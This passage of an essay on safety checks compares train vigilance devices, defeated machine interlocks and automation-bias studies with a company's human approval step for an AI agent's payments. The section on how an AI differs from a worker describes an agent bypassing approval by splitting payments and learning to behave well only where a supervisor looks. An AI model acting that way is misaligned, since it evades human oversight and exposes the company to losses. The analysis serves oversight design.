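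The driver also moved the throttle to its second, third and fourth positions during those minutes. ATSB concluded that the driver was less alert than normal when setting the train in motion. Real driving tasks can evidently become automatic too, at least simple ones that an experienced driver has done thousands of times. When they do, a timer that resets after each task will give a drowsy driver more time before the next alert.

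The driver's own judgement of their alertness was no more reliable. The driver rated the quality of several nights' broken sleep at one out of ten but reported feeling wide awake before the collision.

A worse accident had happened at Jumperkine, also in Western Australia, on 24 December 2019. A freight driver travelled about 158 km past 33 consecutive green signals, then failed to slow for a yellow and a red, and died when his train hit the one in front. The vigilance system worked as designed. It gave a visual alarm after 40 seconds without input and an audible one ten seconds later, and the driver kept responding. But his responses slowed in the 35 minutes before he passed the red signal, according to the ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024).

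Those slower responses resemble the longer pedal releases in the French laboratory. In both cases, a record of how the person responded contained a warning sign that a pass or fail result would miss. A railway could try to use such a record, but like the clerk's review times, it may become less informative once drivers know their employer is judging them by it.

After the Port Hedland collision, BHP proposed random intervals between alerts and a limit on how often the driver could reset the timer in the same way. The Beresfield investigators had recommended similar changes more than 25 years earlier. These changes should make it harder to respond automatically, but a correct response would still show only that the driver was alert enough to find the right button at an unexpected moment, not that the driver would notice a stationary train, as the driver at Port Hedland needed to.

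### When the device becomes part of the work

Each improvement also gives an attentive driver more to do. Foot and Doniol-Shaw studied this on French trams, where designers had built the dead-man control into the hand-held throttle. One widely used design came from the Lyon metro, where drivers hardly needed the throttle because an automatic pilot did most of the driving. Tram drivers had to operate it all day, and they developed disorders of the hands, wrists, arms and shoulders. The Australian rail industry's code of practice, RISSB's *Vigilance Systems and Timing Cycles* (2025), now covers musculoskeletal risks from these devices and warns that badly designed timing can harm a driver's performance.

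Foot and Doniol-Shaw attribute the trouble partly to how French authorities certify trams. A manufacturer must show that a new system is at least as safe overall as an existing one, which encourages it to reuse parts that have already passed. For a new tram on rubber tyres, the manufacturer combined hand-operated dead-man buttons with pedals for accelerating and braking. Foot and Doniol-Shaw found no precedent for this combination in over a century of electric trams, and nobody had asked drivers about it. Bordeaux later received trams with a throttle that drivers in Paris had already rejected. A company that copies another firm's approval screen because an auditor has accepted it could make the same mistake.

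Foot and Doniol-Shaw found that drivers in Saint-Étienne had no complaints about their device, a pedal they hold halfway down with the left foot. Releasing the pedal or pressing it further immediately triggers the emergency brake. Foot and Doniol-Shaw think steady pressure works well because it becomes a background task, while a rhythm of presses would interfere with driving. They found no reports of cheating in Saint-Étienne or in Nantes, which also uses constant pressure. They attribute this to short journeys between stops, supervisors who can board at any stop, and a device that doesn't bother drivers much.

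They conclude that a held pedal is better for trams than a timed device, because it can brake at once, whereas a four-second delay is long enough for a tram to run a red light and cross a junction. But their argument depends on an incapacitated driver releasing the pedal, which they call the only assumption with medical support. The Waterfall accident is a serious problem for this assumption, because an unconscious driver's muscles may well relax, but the weight of his legs can still hold a pedal in place. The Saint-Étienne pedal also stops the tram if the driver presses too hard, but that may not be enough. Sydney's pedal also had to be held in a middle position, and drivers wedged it there with the flag. The weight of a driver's legs could keep it there too. The absence of reported cheating is also fairly weak evidence, because many of the signs of cheating in Sydney were under the drivers'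 desks, where someone had to look for them.

### What crash reports leave out

These accidents all happened despite some device, but they don't show that the devices are useless, because crash investigators mostly see the failures. Suppose a drowsy driver has an even chance of answering each alert. After four alerts, the system will have stopped 15 out of 16 such drivers, usually with nothing worse than a delay. The sixteenth may hit another train, and that crash will be investigated. So a run of crashes in which drivers answered every alert doesn't show that drowsy drivers usually answer them.

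Direct evidence of accidents prevented is hard to find. None of the tram operators whom Foot and Doniol-Shaw met could remember a case of a dead-man device helping, and a national database of tram accidents begun in 2004 recorded none. Few tram drivers collapse at the controls, so this may mean only that the devices are rarely needed. According to one calculation, a vigilance device would have prevented the Waterfall accident, which is useful evidence but less convincing than a count of real cases.

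Railways and investigators broadly agree about what the devices can do. RISSB describes vigilance systems as effective in stopping trains but says they don't ensure constant alertness. ATSB finds that they can detect a driver who is absent or completely incapacitated, but are less effective with one who is tired or distracted. An unconscious driver's legs can hold down a pedal, but he can't press a button on request, so the timed device fixed the fault that killed people at Waterfall. It did much less about tired drivers who can still press buttons.

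In the clerk's case, this suggests that requiring a person to click at the terminal can establish that someone is there. If the company worries that nobody is at the desk when the agent makes its payments, a simple prompt may be enough. If it worries that she has stopped reading, prompting her more often will probably help very little, and answering the prompt might become another habit.

### Checking the train instead of the driver

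Railways can also check what the train is doing instead of inferring safety from the driver's behaviour. Automatic train protection can brake a train that passes a red signal or goes too fast, whether or not the driver is paying attention. Britain's warning system let the driver cancel the automatic brake, and at Ladbroke Grove the driver did so three times. With automatic train protection, braking doesn't depend on whether the driver thinks the signal is green.

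According to the trade magazine ISHN (2013), US investigators said that such a system, called positive train control, would have prevented the Bronx derailment, and some in the railway industry had opposed it because of its cost. The Beresfield investigators thought that a system warning the crew of a missed signal would almost certainly have prevented that accident. Jumperkine had no automatic protection either. An alarm went off in the control centre when the train passed the red signal, but the controller took about 42 seconds to start calling the driver. By then the driver had already begun emergency braking and was five seconds from the collision.

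Haworth and colleagues reported that this technology wasn't considered feasible across the whole New South Wales network, so they concentrated on improving the vigilance device. Railways can also combine the methods. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) lists one arrangement that joins a dead-man control to a train stop, which brakes a train that passes a stop signal, and another that adds a vigilance system linked to driving tasks. Under the second arrangement, the train will still come to a halt after passing a red signal, even if the driver is holding the pedal and pressing the button in a daze.

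Automatic protection works only if someone has defined the danger in advance, as a speed or a signal. The section of track where the Port Hedland trains collided had no signals, and drivers kept their distance by eye, so equipment that enforces signals would have had nothing to enforce. The invoice company faces a similar limit. Its software can block any payment whose account number differs from the one in the contract, even when the clerk has stopped reading. It can't easily check whether a new supplier is genuine or whether anyone needed the goods. The company still needs the clerk's judgement for those payments, and it would learn more about that judgement from a quiz like Schulman's than from another click.

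## Do people defeat safeguards only when it pays? Evidence from machines and cars

Canadian train crews put a weight on a pedal they found tiresome, while tram drivers in Saint-Étienne apparently didn't tamper with a pedal that hardly bothered them. This suggests that people defeat safeguards that get in their way and leave the rest alone. Factories are a better place to check, because they have many more safeguards and researchers have questioned the people who use them. Many factory machines have an interlock, which prevents the machine from running unless a safety condition is met, such as a guard being closed. Workers defeat an interlock by disabling it so that the machine runs anyway.

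### What German safety specialists estimated

The best-known figures come from a 2006 report by HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers and now part of DGUV. Accident records didn't show whether anyone had disabled a safeguard, so the researchers relied on two questionnaires. In 2004 they asked 940 people what share of protective devices in metalworking firms had been defeated. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other employees and managers on training courses.

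Their average answer was just under 37%. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily. The respondents also thought that defeating protective devices caused about a quarter of accidents, and that about a third of firms tolerated it.

These are estimates by people who know factories well, and nobody counted the devices. An inspector may remember the bad factories best. Safety specialists employed by the firms gave a significantly lower figure, though still almost a third. People who repeat the number tend to omit that it is an estimate. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), by a member of the study team, reports that the study "has shown" that around 37% of devices are defeated.

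The second questionnaire covered 202 actual cases. When inspectors found a disabled safeguard on a routine visit, or a worker pointed one out, they recorded the details and asked the operator about it where they could. The cases can't show how common defeat is, and they probably include too many obvious ones, because an inspector can see a dismantled switch more easily than a software change. They are much better evidence about why people defeat safeguards.

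### What the workers gained

In the general survey, 43% of the reasons people gave concerned time, which covered working faster, pressure to perform and higher output. In the 202 cases, about a quarter of the operators said defeating the safeguard sped up their work or raised output, and roughly as many said it let them see what the machine was doing. Others mentioned clearing faults or setting up the machine more quickly, and only 3% saw defeating the safeguard as a sporting challenge.

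Defeating a safeguard was also easy. It took about 12 minutes on average, usually without making or buying anything, and workers could quickly undo 90% of the defeats if an inspector was coming. A few people spent up to three hours on it, presumably because they expected to gain a good deal.

HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a study for Britain's workplace safety regulator, found much the same on computer-controlled cutting machines. It reports that managers, supervisors and operatives all considered defeating interlocks normal. According to the trade-press summary *why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013), the main reasons were poor visibility and jobs that the guard made difficult, such as machining an unusually shaped part. Workers accepted that interlocks protected them, but often thought that the guards on some machines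 were there only to protect the manufacturer legally. The sample was small and came from small and medium-sized firms, so the findings don't show how common any of this is across British industry.

Some of the reasons workers give for bypassing guards may be excuses. Operators of machining centres complained that the guard blocked their view, but the German researchers doubted this. Opening the door doesn't improve the view, because coolant and flying metal chips still obscure the part. The researchers also noted that higher output is a convenient excuse, whether or not bypassing the guard really increases it.

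### Are harmless safeguards left alone?

In *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011), DGUV's guide to assessing the incentive to defeat a device, the German insurers concluded from the study that people don't normally tamper with devices that don't hinder their work, since they would gain nothing.

The 202 cases can't show by themselves that people leave harmless devices alone, because every one involved a defeated safeguard. Showing that would also take a sample of devices that nobody had defeated, with a record of how much each one hindered the work. The same sample would show how many annoying devices workers put up with, which the study doesn't report either.

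Comparing types of safeguard helps a little. Light curtains and laser scanners stop a machine when someone reaches into a dangerous area, and otherwise don't interfere with the work. The 940 respondents thought people defeated these devices relatively rarely, and few of the 202 cases involved them. A later survey by the insurers' research institute, IFA, found a similar difference. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that 45.4% of respondents said people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for a group that included light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats.

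This fits the rule, but light curtains are also harder to defeat by simple means than a door switch. Workers may leave them alone because they don't mind them, because they can't easily defeat them, or both. The later survey's third group is also mixed, since a two-hand control can be quite a nuisance to someone who needs a free hand.

### When the guard makes the job impossible

Workers often had no safe way to do the job, so defeating a safeguard was not always a choice of speed over safety. Workers had defeated safeguards during automatic operation on 100 of the 202 machines, and 60 of those 100 had no safe arrangement for the manual interventions the work required. There was also no such arrangement on 63 of the 82 machines where workers had defeated safeguards for special tasks such as setting up.

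Most of the machines in the study were fairly modern, with 58% dating from 1995 or later. Their designers had provided for normal production but neglected the rest of the job. Only about 9% of operators said they had to defeat the safeguard to do the work, so some may have had a slow or awkward alternative that the inspectors didn't count as a safe arrangement.

The invoice company could make the same mistake. If it tells its agent to pay every supplier on time, and the only clerk who can approve large payments is away until Monday, the agent can't both wait for approval and pay on time. Letting a deputy approve urgent payments would help more than a stricter approval rule.

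Workers also defeated the safeguard on the other 40 machines used in automatic operation, even though these had a safe arrangement. Twelve of the 40 were computer-controlled lathes or milling machines, and the safeguard slowed the work on seven of those. Some lathes had a set-up mode, but it turned the part too slowly for jobs such as sanding, so operators did those jobs in automatic mode with the safeguard disabled. A safe mode may therefore add little protection if it doesn't suit the work.

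### Why the defeat often stays in place

A worker who disables a guard to clear a jam gains nothing by leaving it disabled afterwards, unless the guard also hinders normal production. Yet in 69% of cases workers didn't restore the safeguard for automatic operation, although most could have done so quickly. About 5% of operators didn't know their machine had a defeated safeguard.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that people keep weighing drawbacks against benefits. The researchers' explanation is that someone who has worked on the machine a thousand times without injury starts to feel that nothing ever happens, and stops thinking about the risk. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the danger from defeating the safeguards at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. More than 80% of the operators said they didn't feel unsafe.

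So a worker may first disable a safeguard because of the incentive and then leave it disabled out of habit. She may also be avoiding the effort of restoring it, which takes a few minutes, when she will probably need it out of the way again next week. The study can't separate these explanations. Either way, fixing the cause of the jams won't necessarily bring the guards back, so the company also needs someone to restore them.

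### Managers who look away

In almost 60% of the 202 cases, respondents said the firm tolerated the defeat of the safeguard. The figure was over 70% among operators' own answers. Some 83% of operators thought the defeat benefited the firm. Another 14% of respondents said the firm expected operators to do it, although many of them also described pressure from colleagues. In 19 cases, service staff from the machine's manufacturer had shown workers how to do it.

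Tolerating disabled guards can also hide bad design. As long as the worker can quickly fix a fault with the guard disabled, nobody tells the purchasing department that the machine is badly designed or complains to the manufacturer, so the firm may buy another one. Similarly, if the invoice company's staff quietly split payments to avoid a slow approval, its managers will see suppliers paid on time and conclude that the rule is working.

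IFA's later survey, run between 2019 and 2022, allows a rough comparison between firms where managers tolerated the defeat of safeguards at least sometimes and firms where they didn't. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards in the tolerant firms and 22.9% in the others. Accidents from defeat were about twice as common in the tolerant firms. Two-thirds of respondents thought a clear commitment from management would help prevent defeat.

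Part of the difference may have other causes. Small firms had both more tolerant managers and more defeated machines than large ones. A specialist who notices more defeats is also more likely to know of one that a manager saw. And 22.9% is still a large share of machines for firms where managers supposedly object. SHP, a British safety magazine, reports anecdotal evidence that workers keep defeating safeguards even after enforcement action.

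### Scoring the incentive on one task

IFA turned the study into a method, described in its *A new app* (2018), for finding the tasks that most tempt people to defeat a protective device. For every task and every device, the assessor first asks whether the chosen operating mode permits the task and whether a worker can do it without defeating the device. If either answer is no, the machine isn't safe, and the rest of the scoring doesn't matter. Otherwise the assessor lists what the worker would gain from the defeat, and even a slight gain counts as an incentive. A poster of the assessment table by Pilz (2020), a maker of safety equipment, lists gains such as speed, convenience, precision, a better view, less physical effort and fewer interruptions.

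Suppose a worker adjusting the cutting tool on a lathe has to make five trial cuts and correct the tool after each one. Opening the guard stops the machine. The times below are invented.

| Adjusting the tool | Guard working | Guard defeated | Guard with a slow set-up mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she do it in a permitted way? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time for five trial cuts | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
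| View of the tool | Through a scratched window | Clear | Clear |
| Interruptions to open and close the guard | Five | None | None |

Defeating the original guard saves her five minutes, gives her a better view and lets her work without interruption. In set-up mode, the machine can move slowly with the guard open while she holds down a switch, so defeating the guard would save her only one minute. She would still have some incentive, but most people probably wouldn't spend 12 minutes disabling a switch to save one minute unless they did the job every day.

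In real assessments, the incentive to bypass a safeguard varied with the task. In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, safety staff at four companies rated their own machines against a list of 72 possible incentives. One company rated the probability of bypassing a lathe's guard during tool adjustment as "significant", partly because the guard blocked the view and the lathe had no operating mode for the job. Another company rated the probability as "low" for the interlocked guard on a machine that twists wires together. Its staff found no incentive to bypass the guard because workers monitored the machine from outside while it ran. These ratings are judgements about what workers might do, and the companies didn't check them against what workers did.

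The international standard for interlocks on guards, ISO 14119, uses the same procedure. The final draft of its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a clause on designing machines to minimise the motivation to defeat interlocks, and further measures to make defeat harder. CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2025) adopted the new edition as a European standard. According to KANBrief, manufacturers should first remove the incentive, then obstruct defeat, for example with coded switches, and finally have the machine's controls detect it.

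The order matters because making a safeguard harder to defeat does not solve the problem that led the worker to defeat it. Of the 126 answers describing how workers had defeated a safeguard, 11 involved removing a fixed guard, even though this usually meant undoing several awkward screws.

### Whether removing the incentive works

None of these studies followed the same machines before and after a redesign. The four companies tested whether the assessment tool was useful and easy to use, and the insurers' surveys asked for estimates at one point in time. Even after completing its own later survey, IFA described the 2006 study as the only systematic investigation of the subject.

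The figures over time are inconclusive. In the later survey, respondents estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2% of machines, 10% of them permanently. That is lower than the earlier 37%, but the later survey covered all industries. In wood and metalworking the estimate was 39.6%, after more than a decade of guidance and tougher standards. Even so, 57.3% of respondents believed defeat had become less common in the previous ten years, and only 18.5% thought it had increased.

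Both could be right, because the first study covered devices and the second covered machines. Suppose every machine has two devices, and each has an independent 22% chance of being defeated. Then 39% of machines will have at least one defeated device. The newer figure therefore doesn't show whether the share of defeated devices has fallen a good deal since 2006 or stayed the same.

The evidence for removing incentives to defeat safeguards comes mainly from workers' explanations and from comparing types of device. It is enough to make removing those incentives the sensible first step, especially where the current design makes the job impossible. A proper test would be fairly easy. A firm with 40 similar lathes could add a suitable set-up mode to 20 of them and make unannounced inspections of all 40 for defeated safeguards over the following year.

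### Three requirements in cars

In the United States, most cars of the 1974 model year wouldn't start unless the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. The device could mistake a heavy bag of groceries for an unbelted passenger, and some drivers disconnected it. Still, more people wore belts in these cars than in 1973 models, which had only a warning light and buzzer.

Drivers complained, and Congress ended the requirement within about a year. The Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974 barred the government from requiring such an interlock, or a seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The device had changed many drivers' behaviour, but it annoyed them on every trip and helped them only in a crash. Because enough of them persuaded Congress to end the requirement, they didn't each have to find a way around the device. Schulman feared that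 this kind of pressure would remove his leash, and a company that finds its approval rule slow can drop it without a change in the law.

Alcohol interlocks have lasted much longer, although drivers have a stronger reason to defeat them. Courts and licensing authorities require them for many people convicted of drink-driving. The driver must blow into a breath tester to start the car, and usually again at intervals on the road. The device records the results, and someone checks them. Rearrests for drink-driving fell by about two-thirds while the interlock was fitted, according to a review for the US Community Preventive Services Task Force, but the benefit disappeared after the device was removed.

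Offenders return to old habits after the interlock is removed, which suggests that the device itself caused much of the improvement. Still, those who agree to one may be more careful than those who refuse, and a determined drinker can borrow another car. The interlock measures alcohol on the breath, which is a much better sign of danger than a pressed pedal is of attention. A driver who tampers with it also risks losing the right to drive and leaves a record that the authorities can find. The requirement covers only convicted offenders, who are poorly placed to lobby against it.

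Partly automated cars raise the same problem as railways. They steer and control their speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road, and many check that the driver is attentive by requiring slight pressure on the steering wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, studied people who used Tesla's Autopilot for several weeks. The drivers learned how the reminders worked and responded before the warnings escalated, but continued to do other things while the car drove. They didn't have to disable anything, because a quick touch of the wheel took less effort than paying attention.

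### How an AI system differs from a worker

The circumstances that encourage an AI agent to get around the clerk's approval are quite similar to those that encourage a machine operator to defeat an interlock, although the operator usually endangers herself while the agent puts the company's money at risk. The payment software checks for a click, just as a guard's switch checks for a part in the right position, and neither can detect whether the danger has gone. The company's wish for quick payments can encourage an agent to bypass the check in roughly the way that production targets encourage an operator, but only if the agent's training makes it respond to that incentive, and Langlois and Everitt found that some training methods don't.

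IFA's table would work for the agent with fewer columns. Physical effort, walking distance and a poor view don't matter to software. Nor would the agent disable a check out of fatigue at the end of a long shift. If approval is quick and the agent can finish all its tasks within the rule, it may have less reason than a person to bypass the rule. Speed, interruptions and tasks that the rule makes impossible would still matter.

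The agent can search much more widely, though. The German workers mostly used whatever was at hand, and only four of the 126 answers about method mentioned changes to software, which required expert knowledge. For an AI agent, software is the easiest place to look. Suppose a workaround turns up by chance once in 10,000 attempts. A worker who makes ten attempts a day would take about four years to find it. An agent that practises 100,000 payments in training would find it about ten times, and every copy of the trained agent could then use it. Making a safeguard slightly harder to defeat deters someone who would need 12 minutes and a screwdriver, but it will probably deter the agent much less.

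Speed makes an agent's workaround harder to detect. A disabled switch can sit on a machine for months until an inspector sees it, whereas an agent can split a payment in a fraction of a second and leave nothing out of place. But speed also lets the company search all its payment records every night, while a factory inspector can't visit every machine. These searches only help if the agent can't change the records and someone wants to know what is in them.

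Managers' tolerance of bypassed safeguards could do more harm with an AI agent than with factory workers. A foreman who ignores a disabled machine guard teaches the people around him that nobody minds, but workers differ in their scruples and some will refuse to go along. A company that trains its agent to make payments quickly can reward it for splitting them without any manager noticing, and the habit may spread to every office that uses the agent.

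The agent also can't be injured, and it doesn't fear being fired or jailed unless training has given it some equivalent. Fear of injury seems to have had little effect on the operators in the German cases, since most thought the danger was low. But the researchers sampled defeated machines, so they didn't see the workers who left the guard alone out of fear. There may be many such workers, and a company that replaces them with software loses whatever protection their caution provided.

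Unlike machine designers, AI developers can change what the agent is trying to do. A machine designer can't change the operator's wish to go home on time, and can only build a guard that interferes with it less. An AI developer can redesign the check and also train the agent to use it, as Overman and Bayati did when they rewarded a model for asking at risky steps. But training against only the violations that someone catches is risky. A developer who penalises split payments only when the auditors find them could teach the agent to split them in ways the auditors miss, as one of Langlois and Everitt's agents learned to behave well only where the supervisor looked.

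## Does a person who is present still judge? Evidence from automation-bias studies

Suppose nobody gets around the invoice company's rule, and the clerk opens every request and makes every decision herself. She may still let a bad payment through because the agent told her it was fine. Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1990s by giving people automated advice that is usually right but sometimes wrong and counting how often they notice the errors.

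### Errors of omission and commission

People make an error of omission when they rely on an automated aid and miss a problem that it failed to point out. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation from the aid, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it. The clerk makes an error of omission if the agent's summary leaves out that a supplier changed its bank details last week and she doesn't check. She makes an error of commission if the agent recommends paying an invoice that the company has already paid and she agrees. She clicks the same button in both cases, so a reviewer can't distinguish the two errors from the approval log.

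Researchers also study automation complacency, which means watching a system too little because it seems reliable. It overlaps with automation bias but concerns where someone looks rather than what she decides. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the problem, separates a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting evidence against it that they could easily have found. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. The company could treat the weak form by showing the account number from the contract next to the one in the request, but this would do little for a clerk who sees that the numbers differ and assumes the agent has a reason.

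### How a useful aid makes people miss things

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions for some people, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

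When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught the routine's failures very efficiently, whichever version they had. This is mildly encouraging if a clerk only approves payments, but discouraging if the clerk also has to answer suppliers' calls. The sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watching a quiet display, so they don't show how well people monitor after several hours.

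In a later experiment, published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events, each requiring a button press. Half had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

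Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on their screen. They still gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68.

The aid was therefore worth having in this task, because it was usually right. Skitka's figures imply that students with the aid gave about 13 more correct responses for every 100 events it handled properly, and about 52 fewer for every 100 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would stop helping once it was wrong about one time in five. The calculation counts every event equally, though, and an invoice company could lose more from one missed fraud than it gains from many correct approvals.

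The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so blind faith doesn't explain these errors well. Still, students who thought it erred more often made fewer mistakes, and those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more. The aid didn't improve their steering or make the work feel easier, so they don't seem to have made good use of the attention it saved.

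Skitka also asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane with an engine on fire. The computer indicated that one engine was burning and the gauges indicated the other, and the students knew how often each source was right. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that students in the simulator had probably followed bad instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges, which is the weak form of the bias. Students imagining a fire have more time to think than they would in a real one, but the result suggests that putting the evidence next to the recommendation is worth trying.

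Having a person present won't always prevent errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes experiments in which people looked at information that showed the automation was wrong and made the error anyway. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Medicine offers the most evidence about trained professionals. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011; in print 2012) noted that most research found better overall performance when clinicians used decision support. The review also found that people often failed to recognise the new errors that such systems can introduce. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that the review identified experience and confidence in one's own decision as protections against automation bias, and a disposition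 to trust, heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure as risk factors.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

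These numbers are alarming, but they may exaggerate the harm. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the study doesn't show how well they would have rated the same images alone. Some of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping them. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the radiologists believed they were using a new product, and the simulation's error rate may not match a real product's.

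AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment published in 2026 by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined a set of mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images less often and more briefly when using the tool. This fits an explanation based on attention, though the differences were small.

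Readers did better, however, when the tool raised a false alarm. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy images on which it had marked something suspicious, compared with 21% when they worked alone. The tool displayed a score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured them. In one published example, the scores were only 10% and 35%. Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, found that inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Which kind of error is more common probably depends a good deal on how the system presents its advice.

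| People and kind of failure | Correct when the aid was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Students, event not announced (Skitka) | 59% | 97% without the aid |
| Students, wrong instruction (Skitka) | 35% | None |
| Inexperienced radiologists, wrong rating (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% | 80% with correct ratings |
| Very experienced radiologists, wrong rating (Dratsch and colleagues) | 46% | 82% with correct ratings |
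| Mammogram readers, cancer not marked (AuntMinnie) | 39% | 71% without the aid |

Suppose the clerk in the off-switch game catches 39% of bad payments, the last of the catch rates above, and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones. In the earlier example, where 40% of the agent's large payments were bad, asking her would be worth about 3.3, compared with 2 for paying at once. Even a fairly biased approver is worth consulting when the agent errs that often. If only 1% of the payments are bad, the agent would do better without her unless a bad payment loses more than about 13 times what a good one gains. A fraudulent payment may well lose that much, since the company could lose the whole amount.

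### Advice from language models

A chatbot's fluent, confident answer might mislead people more than a mark on an X-ray. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Studies do show that people follow wrong answers from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that evidence of automation bias in tasks involving generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025.

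Some of this newer evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a language model's response, and again after seeing its reasoning. When the response was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better or even worse, and the reasoning didn't help. But a physician who rightly ignored a bad response would also have left her diagnosis unchanged. Participants tended to rate biased responses neutrally or negatively, so some probably noticed a problem. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is also extremely wide, from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

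Timing may matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming their first ideas, and found a sign of over-reliance. An assistant that speaks this early gives the physician little chance to form her own view, whereas the clerk could form one if the software let her see the invoice first.

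The best recent evidence that people who are present still judge comes from a 2026 cardiology trial. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed patients with help from AMIE, a medical language model. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists identified most hallucinations, and their assessments with AMIE had fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, and AMIE would correct itself when asked about one.

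The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they didn't notice. Still, the trial shows that people can improve a language model's work under reasonable conditions. These cardiologists were working in their own field and could question the model. The invoice clerk could do something similar if she knew the suppliers, could ask the agent why an account had changed, and checked the answer against a record the agent hadn't written.

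### People who trust too little, or only when it suits them

People can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model would have scored far higher by copying its answers, although they may not have known how to get its best ones.

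An approver who rejects good advice gives even a loyal agent a reason to bypass her, as in the off-switch game. Experiments that include only wrong advice can't detect this problem, because a person who ignores every recommendation will look like an excellent overseer.

People's stated trust in AI is also a poor predictor of how much they rely on it. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one experiment they describe, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but relied on it anyway. In another study they reviewed, people who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it too much, those who knew very little tended to avoid it, and those who knew a lot relied on it most appropriately. A short course on AI could conceivably move the clerk from avoiding AI to relying on it too much.

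Several of the reviewed studies found no automation bias. In one, participants made decisions about teachers' jobs using an algorithm's scores. They were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of Dutch teachers with similar scores, so they followed the algorithm when it agreed with a stereotype. Two other studies also found that people mainly accepted advice that confirmed what they already believed. A clerk with this habit might act on the agent's warnings about suppliers she distrusts and dismiss its warnings about old friends, and her approval rate could still look normal.

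### Why training and a second person help so little

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and explained both largely by attention. People become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

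This account explains why a warning would do little. A pilot who has learned about automation bias still has the same instruments to watch and the same reliable computer monitoring some of them. A colleague has competing work too, and each may rely on the other to check. Skitka cites research in which people made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task in groups of three as they did alone.

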